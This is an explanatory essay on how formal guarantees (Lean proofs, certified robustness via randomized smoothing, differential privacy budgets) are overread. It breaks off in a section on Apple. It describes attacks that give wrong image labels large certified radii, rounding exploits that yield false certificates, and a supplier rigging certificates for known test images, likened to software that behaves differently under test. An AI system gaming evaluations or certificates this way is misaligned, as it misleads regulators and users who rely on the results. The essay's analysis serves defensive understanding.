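# How Narrow Technical Guarantees Are Overread in Claims About AI Safety

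## What a formal guarantee says and how it comes to be overread

A formal guarantee is a statement about a system, proved mathematically from stated assumptions. Programmers have long sought such proofs for compilers and cryptographic code. In AI, researchers have proved that certain image classifiers give the same answer when someone alters the picture slightly, and that certain training methods limit how much any one record can influence a model. Other guarantees concern watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals in AI output that a detector can recognise. Some researchers have also proposed proving that whole AI systems are safe.

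Each guarantee concerns one property and holds only under certain conditions. These conditions, called scope qualifiers, include the guarantee's parameter values, the unit it protects and the attacks it covers. People often describe these systems with broader words like "secure", "private" or "authentic". A reader who sees only those words may overread the guarantee, which means taking a true guarantee to establish more than it does. An organisation that believes its model is secure because of this mistake has little reason to pay for a second safeguard.

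### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has five parts: a property, an object that has the property, a range of cases, parameter values, and assumptions. A theorem about file compression shows how they fit together. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura describes how an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and then proved theorems about the new version. The main theorem is that, for every compression level and every file smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes,

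decompress(compress(*file*, *level*)) = *file*.

The property is that decompression undoes compression. The object is a pair of functions in the Lean program, not the original C library. The cases are all files below the size limit at all compression levels, far too many to test. The parameter is the limit, one gigabyte. De Moura explains that the AI needed some bound to finish its proof and chose one that was big enough, whereas a human engineer would probably have done without one. The formula leaves out the assumptions. Anyone who runs the program and relies on the theorem also relies on Lean's compiler, its runtime (the supporting code that allocates memory and reads files) and the machine the program runs on.

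The property is the easiest of these parts to misjudge. Suppose a programmer has to write a sorting program and prove that its output is always in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. The theorem is true for every input, but the program is useless. *Week 9*, a course text on writing specifications in Lean, uses this case to explain why a definition of sorting must also require the output to contain exactly the elements of the input, each as many times as before. The University of Maryland's course notes *Sorting* express this condition by counting the copies of each value, which must be equal in the input and output.

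With both conditions, the theorem matches what most people mean by sorting, but it doesn't cover speed. Both courses prove insertion sort correct, but the proof doesn't show that the algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the list's length, which someone with a billion records would want to know.

Similarly, the zlib theorem doesn't guarantee that compression makes files smaller. It would hold even if *compress* and *decompress* both returned every file unchanged. The evidence that the Lean program does shrink files comes from the original library's test suite, which it passed.

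It is easy to see what has been proved in a toy example, but finding out takes real work in a large one. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only an attempted proof. A mathematician would spot that mistake at once. Mistakes are harder to spot in the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math announced in October 2026, because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the definitions of the sporadic groups,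 the exceptional cases in the classification, were right.

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, is an example of a full accounting. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof on four grounds: experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the vetted statement, and several proof checkers had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. For one of them, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that this guarantee assumes a certain set theory is consistent, and that bugs in the compiler or runtime could still cause problems.

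### Why people want proofs

Researchers seek formal guarantees because defences built against particular attacks have a poor record. An attacker can often change a classifier's output by altering the input so slightly that a person sees no difference. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how successive defences against such attacks fared. Early attacks computed the alteration in a single step, and adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, reduced their success. Attackers then used several steps. Another training technique, defensive distillation, countered these new attacks until researchers found ways around it too. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defenders overlooked, so a defence's success against earlier attacks is poor evidence that none remains.

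A proof comes with a threat model, the stated list of what an attacker can do and know. The proof rules out every attack within that list, including those nobody has invented yet. Defenders can then focus on other attacks, which is useful even when the proof covers only a small family of attacks.

Testing and review can miss serious bugs in ordinary software too. De Moura's example is Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed the private communications of millions of users and that reviewers missed for two years. "Testing provides confidence. Proof provides a guarantee," de Moura writes, which is fair as a claim about the property stated in the theorem.

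### Proofs and audits

An audit tests a claimed guarantee by looking for a violation. It can refute the claim but cannot prove it, because an audit shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found, while a proof limits how bad the worst case can be.

Take a guarantee about privacy. Let W be the most that a model could ever leak about one person, over all possible training data and all attackers in the threat model. Nobody can observe W directly. A proof supplies a number U and establishes that W is at most U. An auditor tries particular attacks, and if the best of them leaks an amount B, then W is at least B. Together,

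B ≤ W ≤ U.

If an auditor finds that B is greater than U, something is wrong with the theorem, the code or the assumptions. If B is small, the auditor has learned that these attacks extract little information. W may still be as high as U, and without a proof it has no known upper limit.

*Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) applies the same logic to whether training has found the best network it could. The method is to build rival networks of the same design. A rival with a lower loss (a lower error score on the same data) proves that the trained network falls short of the best by at least the difference. If no rival has a lower loss, the conclusion is "only suite-relative", meaning that it applies only to the rivals that were built. An upper bound on the shortfall requires a separate proof that the challenges cover every direction in which an improvement could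 lie. The paper shows why this proof is needed with a construction in which the final layer is, infinitely many times, exactly the best possible for the layers beneath it, yet the whole network converges to a solution that is not the best.

The auditor also has too many possible inputs to test. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different sixteen-byte files alone, so a hundred million test runs would cover only a tiny fraction of them. A long run of random tests without a failure is decent evidence that failures are rare among random inputs, but attackers choose their inputs and may find one that fails.

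A proved upper bound, U, may be well above the true value. In an experiment where Yeganegi and colleagues knew the right answer, their bounds were within factors of 1.74 to 3.02 of the true shortfall, and many useful theorems are much looser. A weak bound therefore does not show that a system behaves badly. An audit can help show how tight the bound is, because if an attack comes close to U, the bound cannot be much improved. Audits also exercise the system on a real machine, including everything the proof assumed.

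### Overreading and other failures

A guarantee can also be wrong because its theorem is false, and the remedy then is to check the mathematics again. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena reports that three of them, none of which came with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

In a faulty implementation, the mathematics is right but the code departs from it. Proof checkers have had such faults too. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), that release fixed a bug that let a malicious program make Lean accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Weeks later, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits described another bug and included a screenshot in which Lean appears to approve a bogus proof a few lines long. Correcting the code fixes this kind of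 failure, and Lean's developers have patched both bugs.

Fraud requires a speaker who knows that the claim is untrue.

Overreading can happen even when the theorem is true, the code is faithful to it and everyone involved is honest, because the error is in what somebody concludes from the theorem. Readers have to compare the theorem with the sentence that describes it to find the error, since rechecking the proof won't reveal it.

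OpenAI's release shows how easily a formal guarantee can be overread. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but Xena found that in around 38 cases the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that a computer had checked the main result would be overreading, even though OpenAI only supplied some code with each paper and never claimed that it covered the main theorem.

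### Five gaps

The step from theorem to conclusion can fail in five ways, which later cases combine in various proportions.

In a property gap, the reader thinks the theorem proves a different property from the one it states. For example, the reader takes "in ascending order" to mean "sorted", or "the answer will not change" to mean "the answer is right". Cullen and colleagues criticise the second inference in the case of certified classifiers.

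A unit gap occurs when the reader has in mind a different unit or population from the one the guarantee covers. A limit on the influence of one document gives weaker protection to someone who wrote forty of them. An error rate that holds for one population of texts may not hold for another.

A parameter gap arises when a guarantee covers the right property and the right unit, but its numerical bound is too weak to matter. In its basic form, differential privacy lets one unit of data change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 485 million when ε is 20, though the theorem is equally rigorous in both cases.

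An assumption gap occurs when the "if" part of an "if–then" theorem doesn't hold where people use the system. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two hypotheses about the minimum time that certain basic computations need. The many conditional hardness results that rest on those hypotheses are still valid as implications, but they no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard.

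The part-to-whole gap occurs when a reader applies a claim proved about one component to the entire system. The system may still fail because of components the proof doesn't cover, or because of the connections between components.

The Lean version of zlib shows both of the last two gaps. A programmer had an AI agent attack it over a weekend and reported the outcome in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The post introduces the program as "entirely free of implementation bugs", which is the programmer's own interpretation of the result, and then tests that claim. De Moura had described the result more carefully, conceding that "the gap between this result and a verified software stack is real."

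The agent removed nothing from the program's working Lean code and ran it 105,823,818 times on deliberately awkward inputs. It found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but it crashed the program with a 156-byte archive whose header gave the content size as several exabytes. The code that opens archives used that size without checking it and requested more memory than the machine had. No theorem covered that code, so a claim about the whole program would have relied on proofs about only part of it.

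The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct when the program runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requested 24 + *n* bytes of memory. For the largest *n* that a 64-bit machine can represent, that sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime set aside only 23 bytes and then allowed far more data to be read into them. This was an assumption gap, and it affected every version of Lean up to that time.

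Neither bug contradicts the theorem about compression and decompression, and the clean result for the application code is good evidence that the Lean approach helped. The post compares this result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a partly proved C compiler, in which Yang and colleagues found bugs in the unproved front end but none in the proved optimisation passes.

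## Certified radii for image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The usual large test is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Classifiers score well on it but are still vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are photographs with the barely visible alterations described earlier.

A certified classifier returns a number along with its answer. The number is the certified radius, and the guarantee is that no alteration smaller than the radius changes the answer. Everything then depends on how one measures the size of an alteration. To a computer, a colour image is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel, which here run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The most common measure of size, the ℓ2 norm, squares the change in each number, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

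‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²),

where δ is the list of changes and d is the count of numbers in the image. All the images within the radius form a ball around the original.

### Randomized smoothing

The leading method for large images is randomized smoothing, which takes any classifier (the base classifier) and builds a second one from it (the smoothed classifier). In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the version of the guarantee that later work uses.

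The program makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to each. The noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the designer chooses the curve's width, σ. The base classifier labels every noisy copy, and the most common label is the smoothed classifier's answer. The guarantee applies only to that answer, and the base classifier on its own may be as fragile as ever.

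Next the program bounds the vote shares. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Nobody can compute these exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them from the votes and uses a cautious lower bound for pA and a cautious upper bound for pB. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, follow the usual practice of taking 100,000 noisy copies and accepting a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. If the vote is too close, the program abstains. Otherwise it returns the radius

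R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The radius is larger when the vote is more lopsided. It also grows with σ, provided the base classifier can still recognise the picture through the noise.

The formula works because the noisy copies of an image closely resemble the noisy copies of a slightly altered image. When the alteration is small compared with σ, the two clouds of copies overlap so much that the vote can't swing far. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier, out of all those that fit the observed vote, would lose the most votes when the cloud moves. With two classes, the answer is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. Even in that case the winning label keeps a share of at least

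Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ turns a point on the bell curve back into the area to its left. This share stays above one half for as long as the alteration is smaller than R. The argument assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16. An alteration of size 0.5 leaves the winning label with at least 91% of the votes, and one of size 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%. At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to one half, so the guarantee ends. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the cautious bound on pA stays a little below 1, so at σ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed about 1.9.

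*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as producing "a deterministic robustness guarantee over an ℓ2 ball". That is correct when the vote shares are known exactly, but programs estimate them by sampling, so the radius they report can be wrong. At the usual setting, which allows up to a 0.1% chance of error per image, a service that certifies a million images would issue up to about a thousand false certificates on average.

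Two other families of methods need no sampling and have no such failure rate. Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the image with the range of values an attacker could give it, then works out the range of every number inside the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the chosen class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the range can alter the answer. The method takes a lot of computation, and in *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran it only on a small network for handwritten digits. Lipschitz methods build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate, K, as the image changes. With two classes, a score of 3 above the boundary and a K of 2 give a radius of 1.5. Multiplying the rates of all the layers gives an upper bound on K, but this bound is often far too large to be useful. In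 *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep the bound tight by using layers that preserve distances. They trained networks with one to two billion parameters, which improved on earlier Lipschitz models' certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1.

### How far a radius reaches

A radius of 1.16 is small for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Image files usually store each number as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible step is 1/255. Nobody would notice if every number were raised by one level, but that alteration has size √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each, which has size √3 ≈ 1.73. Both alterations are larger than 1.16, so the certificate doesn't cover them.

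Neither alteration would necessarily fool the classifier. The worst-case formula allows the winning label's share to drop to 24% after the one-level brightening, but the actual share might stay at 99%. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any alteration larger than R, there is some base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer would change, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. The classifier in use is probably not that worst case. Earlier proofs had given smaller radii for the same smoothed classifiers, and the larger radii that Cohen and colleagues proved reflected better knowledge of those classifiers, not any increase in their sturdiness.

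The choice of norm can matter more than the number. Cullen, Montague and colleagues, whose 2025 position paper criticises the leap from certified robustness to security, set out how to convert between norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and for an image of d numbers

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

For the 224-by-224 image, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.16/388 ≈ 0.003. That is about three-quarters of one level, which is less than the smallest change an image file can record. An ℓ∞ certificate that allows a change of one level everywhere covers the brightening of size 1.52, but not a change of two levels to a single number, which has an ℓ2 size below 0.01. Neither certificate is stronger overall, and a reader who learns that a model is "certified robust" without learning the norm can't tell which alterations the proof covers.

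Researchers compare models by certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives figures of 64.4% and 52.4% at those radii for an older method that cleans up the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator trained to remove noise. The paper's own method, which picks a noise level for each image, reaches 60.6% and 48.0%.

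On ImageNet, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports better results than every rival in its comparison except the methods that use diffusion models. The record may be somewhat above 64.4%, since *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports an average gain of 5.3% over a diffusion-based method. At 64.4%, more than a third of the test photographs lack a correct, certified answer at radius 0.5, which is only a third of the size of the one-level brightening.

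### Correct answers and untouched inputs

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from the input image to the nearest image that the classifier would label differently. Cullen, Montague and colleagues stress that the radius does not establish that the label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the image. Inferring either from the radius is a property gap.

A classifier that returns the same class for every input is useless, but its certified radius is infinite because no alteration changes its answer. Something close to this can happen by accident. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a training run on photographs of house numbers in which accuracy fell to 19.6%, the share of the most common digit, and stayed there for 300 rounds of training. A model that always answers with that digit has a certified accuracy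 of 19.6% at every radius. In the same paper, two working models for a different set of photographs have a certified accuracy of zero at radius 0.2. The paper recommends always reading certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy. A constant answer would gain little on ImageNet, where it would be right about 0.1% of the time because there are 1,000 classes.

The field's definitions make it easy to confuse a certified answer with a correct one. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, and Voráček and Hein include the correct label in their definition of "certifiably robust". Researchers can do this because they know the correct label of every test image. Someone who uses the classifier on new photographs doesn't have the labels, and the program computes the radius without them. If the classifier mistakes a wolf for a husky and consistently labels noisy copies of the photograph "husky",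 the program will still report a radius.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph and the program certifies the altered version with radius R. If the alteration was smaller than R, the original lies inside the ball, so it would have received the same answer and the attacker achieved nothing. If the alteration was larger than R, the certificate doesn't show what answer the original would have received. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes a certificate as "guaranteeing that the input image is not an ℓp-bounded adversarial example". This is accurate only if the reader keeps the word "bounded" and remembers that the bound is the radius on that particular certificate.

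### Certificates for wrong answers

Ghiasi and colleagues acted as attackers, altering images by more than the certified radius while trying to keep them natural-looking. They obtained wrong answers that also had large certified radii.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, did the same with smaller alterations. They started from 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each model and noise level, and attacked three kinds of smoothed classifier: a single network, an ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies. In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40, and an alteration of size 4 produced a wrong answer with a radius of 1.23. The earlier attack needed an alteration of size 13 on the same photograph and obtained a radius of 1.14.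 They used 1,000 noisy copies for each estimate. At σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 1.23, so every noisy copy of the altered photograph probably received the wrong label.

When any wrong answer counted as a success, the attack succeeded on nearly all the photographs against the ensemble at the lowest noise level. That rate may include abstentions, because the formal definition of success in that setting covers every case where the classifier fails to certify the original label. The figures for targeted attacks are easier to interpret because they count only images certified as the class the attackers had chosen in advance. The targeted rate exceeded 80% against the ensemble at the lowest noise level, compared with just over 20% for the earlier attack, and was lower at higher noise levels. DensePure was the most resistant of the three.

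An alteration of size 4, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, would change each colour value by about 2.6 levels out of 255, but this attack concentrates its changes in parts of the picture. Vo and colleagues asked people to choose the more natural of two attacked images, and 58% to 74% of choices favoured their attack over the earlier one, depending on the size of the alteration. This shows an improvement over the earlier attack, but the test didn't measure how often a person who saw only the attacked image would suspect anything.

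None of these results contradicts the smoothing theorem, as both groups point out, because every successful alteration was larger than the original image's certified radius. Vo and colleagues write that "the attack does not invalidate the certificates produced". Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that certified defences "are not inherently secure" and that people should be careful about taking a certificate as a sign of a correct label. Someone who read only the words "breaking certified defences" in the two titles could overread the attacks too, and believe that the proofs had failed.

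A plausible rule for running such a system is to accept an answer if its radius is large and send the rest to a person. That rule did fail, because it would have accepted some of the attacked images more readily than the originals.

### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after almost every operation. Researchers have shown that this mismatch produces false certificates.

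In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for alterations within the computed radius that change the classifier's answer, which the theory rules out. They succeeded in over 50% of attempts on linear classifiers with random weights and in up to 15% on a neural network for handwritten digits. They measured the alterations in those tests with ordinary software, which also rounds, but the rates stayed above zero, though lower, under a stricter measurement. Many of the violations differ in size from the radius only around the thirteenth decimal place, and few users would care about those. Still, subtracting a small safety margin does not always solve the problem, because the error can grow with the number of features and operations, and some attacks succeeded even against a radius reduced by 0.1. Jin and colleagues recommend carrying an upper and a lower bound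 through every step of the calculation, so that rounding can never make the radius too large.

Voráček and Hein found failures much deeper inside the ball. They constructed a classifier for which randomized smoothing certified a radius of 1.26, although the answer changed at a distance of about 0.8. They also proved that a classifier exists with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They designed these classifiers to exploit rounding. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, a corrected procedure gave nearly the same certificates as the usual one, with almost no extra computation.

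The main danger is therefore a dishonest supplier rather than bad luck. Voráček and Hein compare this risk to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. They expect regulators to ask for evidence of robustness in safety-critical systems, and a company that knew the test images could prepare false certificates. Regulators could prevent this particular fraud by requiring the corrected procedure.

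A related problem affects programs that verify networks without random noise. These verifiers may prove a property of a network as it would behave with full precision, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds differently or adds numbers in a different order. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports no known verifier that is free of this problem, and suggests that a solution will need strong assumptions about the machine that runs the network. Those assumptions would further limit what the certificate covers.

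### How papers describe certified models

Many descriptions of certified defences state the conditions on the guarantee. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) says these defences provide "mathematical guarantees on model behavior within predefined perturbation bounds", which is short and accurate. The conference abstract by Ghiasi and colleagues uses the word "impossible", but only for adversarial examples "in the certificate bound".

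Other descriptions are broader. Lei and colleagues write that certified defences aim "to end the mouse-and-cat game" of attack and defence, and note that many consider randomized smoothing the "gold standard". Certification does end that game within the radius, but the attacks on DensePure and the other smoothed classifiers show that it continues outside. Hu and colleagues motivate their work with autonomous driving and medical images, where the threats include dirt, glare and stickers. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels can alter an image by as much as √1,200 ≈ 35, about thirty times the radius in the worked example. They do define certified robustness precisely, with its norm and radius, a few lines later.

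A more serious case is *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), which presents a much faster version of smoothing. Lin and colleagues write that it "preserves formal robustness guarantees" and call it "a deployment-ready certification framework". Their program runs the network once, instead of on thousands of noisy copies, then approximates how its scores would respond to noise and draws samples from that approximation. It uses the samples to compute a statistical bound on the approximation's vote share, but the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires a bound on the vote share of the real network under real noise. Lin and colleagues prove that one of their approximations becomes accurate as the spread of the scores shrinks, but their algorithm makes no allowance for whatever error remains.

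The paper's own comparison suggests that this error could be large. For networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing gives a certified accuracy of 0.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, while the fast method gives 81.1%. On ImageNet, the figures are 0.2% and 58.2%. Ordinary smoothing with 100,000 copies estimates the vote share to within a fraction of a percentage point, so it can't have overlooked large radii on most of the images. If the networks behind each pair of figures are similar, the approximation must be far more stable under noise than the network it approximates, and most of the fast method's radii are too large. The method may give a useful estimate of robustness, but the word "certified" suggests a proven lower bound, and a buyer who wanted certificates on a small device couldn't easily tell the difference.

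All of these descriptions come from research papers. Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed system that relied on such certificates in 2022.

### What a partial certificate is worth

Defenders of certification can reply that even a small radius rules out a whole family of attacks, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues credit certified defences with doing this.

With a certified radius of 1.16, an attacker can change any 87,000 of the image's 150,528 numbers by one level each without changing the classifier's answer. These changes alone produce more than 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ different images, far too many to test. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows every detail of the network. For threats limited to tiny changes, such as faint interference on a camera's signal, the certificate therefore gives stronger assurance than any test could.

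The reply is weaker against an attacker who can choose freely, because the attacker only needs an alteration that escapes notice. The one-level brightening shows that a change can be well outside the ball without people seeing it. The experiments by Vo and colleagues are direct evidence, since they often succeeded with alterations of size 2 to 10. They did have to make larger changes because of the certificate than they would otherwise have needed. The theorem doesn't address whether that extra size makes an attack detectable, which depends on the people or software watching for it.

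Certification can also lower accuracy on photographs that nobody has attacked. Sun and colleagues report that, for the diffusion-based method, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1.0 raises certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from zero to 24.0% but reduces ordinary accuracy from 74.4% to 56.0%. Certification is slow, too. Lin and colleagues measured about two minutes per ImageNet photograph for ordinary smoothing, and Lei and colleagues report that certifying a single image with DensePure can take 52 minutes. These drawbacks are easier to justify when small alterations are a large part of the real threat.

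Publishing the radii may help attackers. Cullen, Liu and colleagues devised an attack that uses certificates to guide its search. It found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its typical alteration was more than 10% smaller. They recommend keeping certificates confidential, and warn that calling a model robust to adversarial examples could give non-experts "a false sense of security". The attack can also be used to check how close a radius is to the largest possible. If an alteration only slightly larger than the radius changes the classifier's answer, the radius could not have been much larger.

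## Privacy budgets in differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. If the result would have been much the same without that person's data, it can't reveal much that came from them.

The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on the privacy budget, ε, which the phrase "differentially private" doesn't specify. A column for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the phrase to calling a bridge "weight limited". Every bridge has a weight limit, so people need to know what the limit is. Likewise, every database has an ε, which is infinite if the database has no protection at all.

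### The definition

Randomized response, a survey method from 1965, is the simplest example. To answer a sensitive yes-or-no question, each person secretly flips a coin. They tell the truth if it lands heads; otherwise they flip again and say yes on heads and no on tails. People whose true answer is yes will say yes three times in four, and everyone else will say yes one time in four. A single yes therefore proves little, but the noise averages out over a large survey. If 40% of people say yes, the true share is about 30%.

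Changing one person's true answer changes the probability of either reply by at most a factor of 3. This gives the method an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1 (Cyffers, 2025, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*).

The general definition covers any randomised procedure M. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

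Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one unit, often one person's record. S could be the set of all trained models that can output Alice's phone number. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so adding Alice's data cannot raise or lower the probability of producing such a model by more than a factor of e^ε, apart from the small allowance δ.

Even a small δ can allow some records to be disclosed in full. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. If δ were 1 in 100,000 and the dataset held a million people, the procedure would publish about ten people's full records. Designers therefore want δ to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

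Definitions also differ on whether neighbouring datasets are formed by adding or removing a record, or by replacing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so ε can be up to twice as large under the replacement definition. Damien Desfontaines notes in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* that the US Census Bureau used replacement for its 2020 releases, which makes its budgets look larger in comparison with those of organisations that didn't. The choice of unit matters more, and it is central to the case of VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy.

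### From a budget to an observer's odds

With δ = 0, the definition limits how far an output can shift someone's beliefs. Suppose an observer sees an output O and wants to know whether it came from D, which contains Alice's record, or from D′, which doesn't. Bayes' rule gives

Pr[D | O] / Pr[D′ | O] = (Pr[D] / Pr[D′]) × (Pr[O | D] / Pr[O | D′]).

The left side is the observer's odds after seeing the output. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the last is the likelihood ratio. As *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* explains, differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, so the observer's odds can grow by at most that factor.

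A suspicion of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 9, which is a probability of 2.72/11.72, or 23%. The table gives the maximum probability for other budgets, and for an observer who starts with a suspicion of one in a million.

| ε | Largest growth in odds | A 10% suspicion can reach | A one-in-a-million suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% | 3 in a million |
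| 2 | 7.4 times | 45% | 7 in a million |
| 4 | 55 times | 86% | 55 in a million |
| 7 | 1,097 times | 99% | 1 in about 900 |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | over 99.99% | 55% |

These are upper limits, and most outputs will change an observer's beliefs by less. At ε = 1 the limit is useful by itself. At ε = 7 it still protects rare secrets to some extent, but an observer who already suspected someone could become nearly certain.

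### Facts about groups

The calculation assumes that the observer learns about Alice only through her own record, but other people's records can also be informative. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that Alice smokes raises her premium. The study has changed the insurer's beliefs about Alice, perhaps by far more than a factor of e^ε. Differential privacy allows this inference because the insurer would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had refused to take part.

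*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) applies several versions of differential privacy to the 2020 US census. It describes the traditional method of protecting official statistics, which compares what an attacker could learn about a person from a data release with what the attacker would have known without it. Differential privacy instead compares the release with a similar release that leaves out the person's data. Taking differential privacy to mean that a release reveals nothing about individuals is an example of a property gap.

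Some systems are built to predict the private information itself. Cyffers gives the example of a model that predicts which advertisements a user will click, trained under a version of differential privacy that protects only the record of clicks. If the model is accurate, it reveals the information the training was supposed to protect, whatever the privacy budget.

### Repeated releases

If a company publishes two results from the same data, with budgets ε₁ and ε₂, each can multiply an observer's odds by its own factor. Together they can multiply the odds by

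e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

Budgets therefore add up across releases, a property researchers call composition. Seven releases at ε = 1 have a combined budget of 7, and an observer's 10% suspicion about someone could rise as high as 99%, compared with 23% after one release. LinkedIn lets marketers query data about the users who engage with their posts. Desfontaines lists the service's budget as 0.15 per query but 34.9 for everything one analyst can ask about a user in a month.

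The sum is an upper limit on the total privacy loss. When δ is above zero, more careful accounting can often give a smaller limit for the same releases. Processing a published result uses no more of the budget unless someone goes back to the original data.

Older methods have no comparably orderly way to account for combined releases. Under k-anonymity, for example, every person in a published table shares their identifying details, such as postcode and age, with at least k − 1 others. An attacker can still single someone out by combining two tables that each meet this condition. Composition in differential privacy lets an organisation plan for such combinations, but it also means that a small ε for one release is weak evidence of the privacy of a system that makes releases every day.

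### Apple's daily budget

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to learn which words and emoji were popular among its users. Craig Federighi, its head of software engineering, told developers that the technique would allow this "while keeping the information of each individual user completely private" (Hackett, 2016, *Here's How Apple Balances Data Analysis With Privacy*). Apple chose local differential privacy, in which each device adds noise to its data before sending it so that users don't have to trust the company's servers, but it didn't publish the privacy budget, ε.

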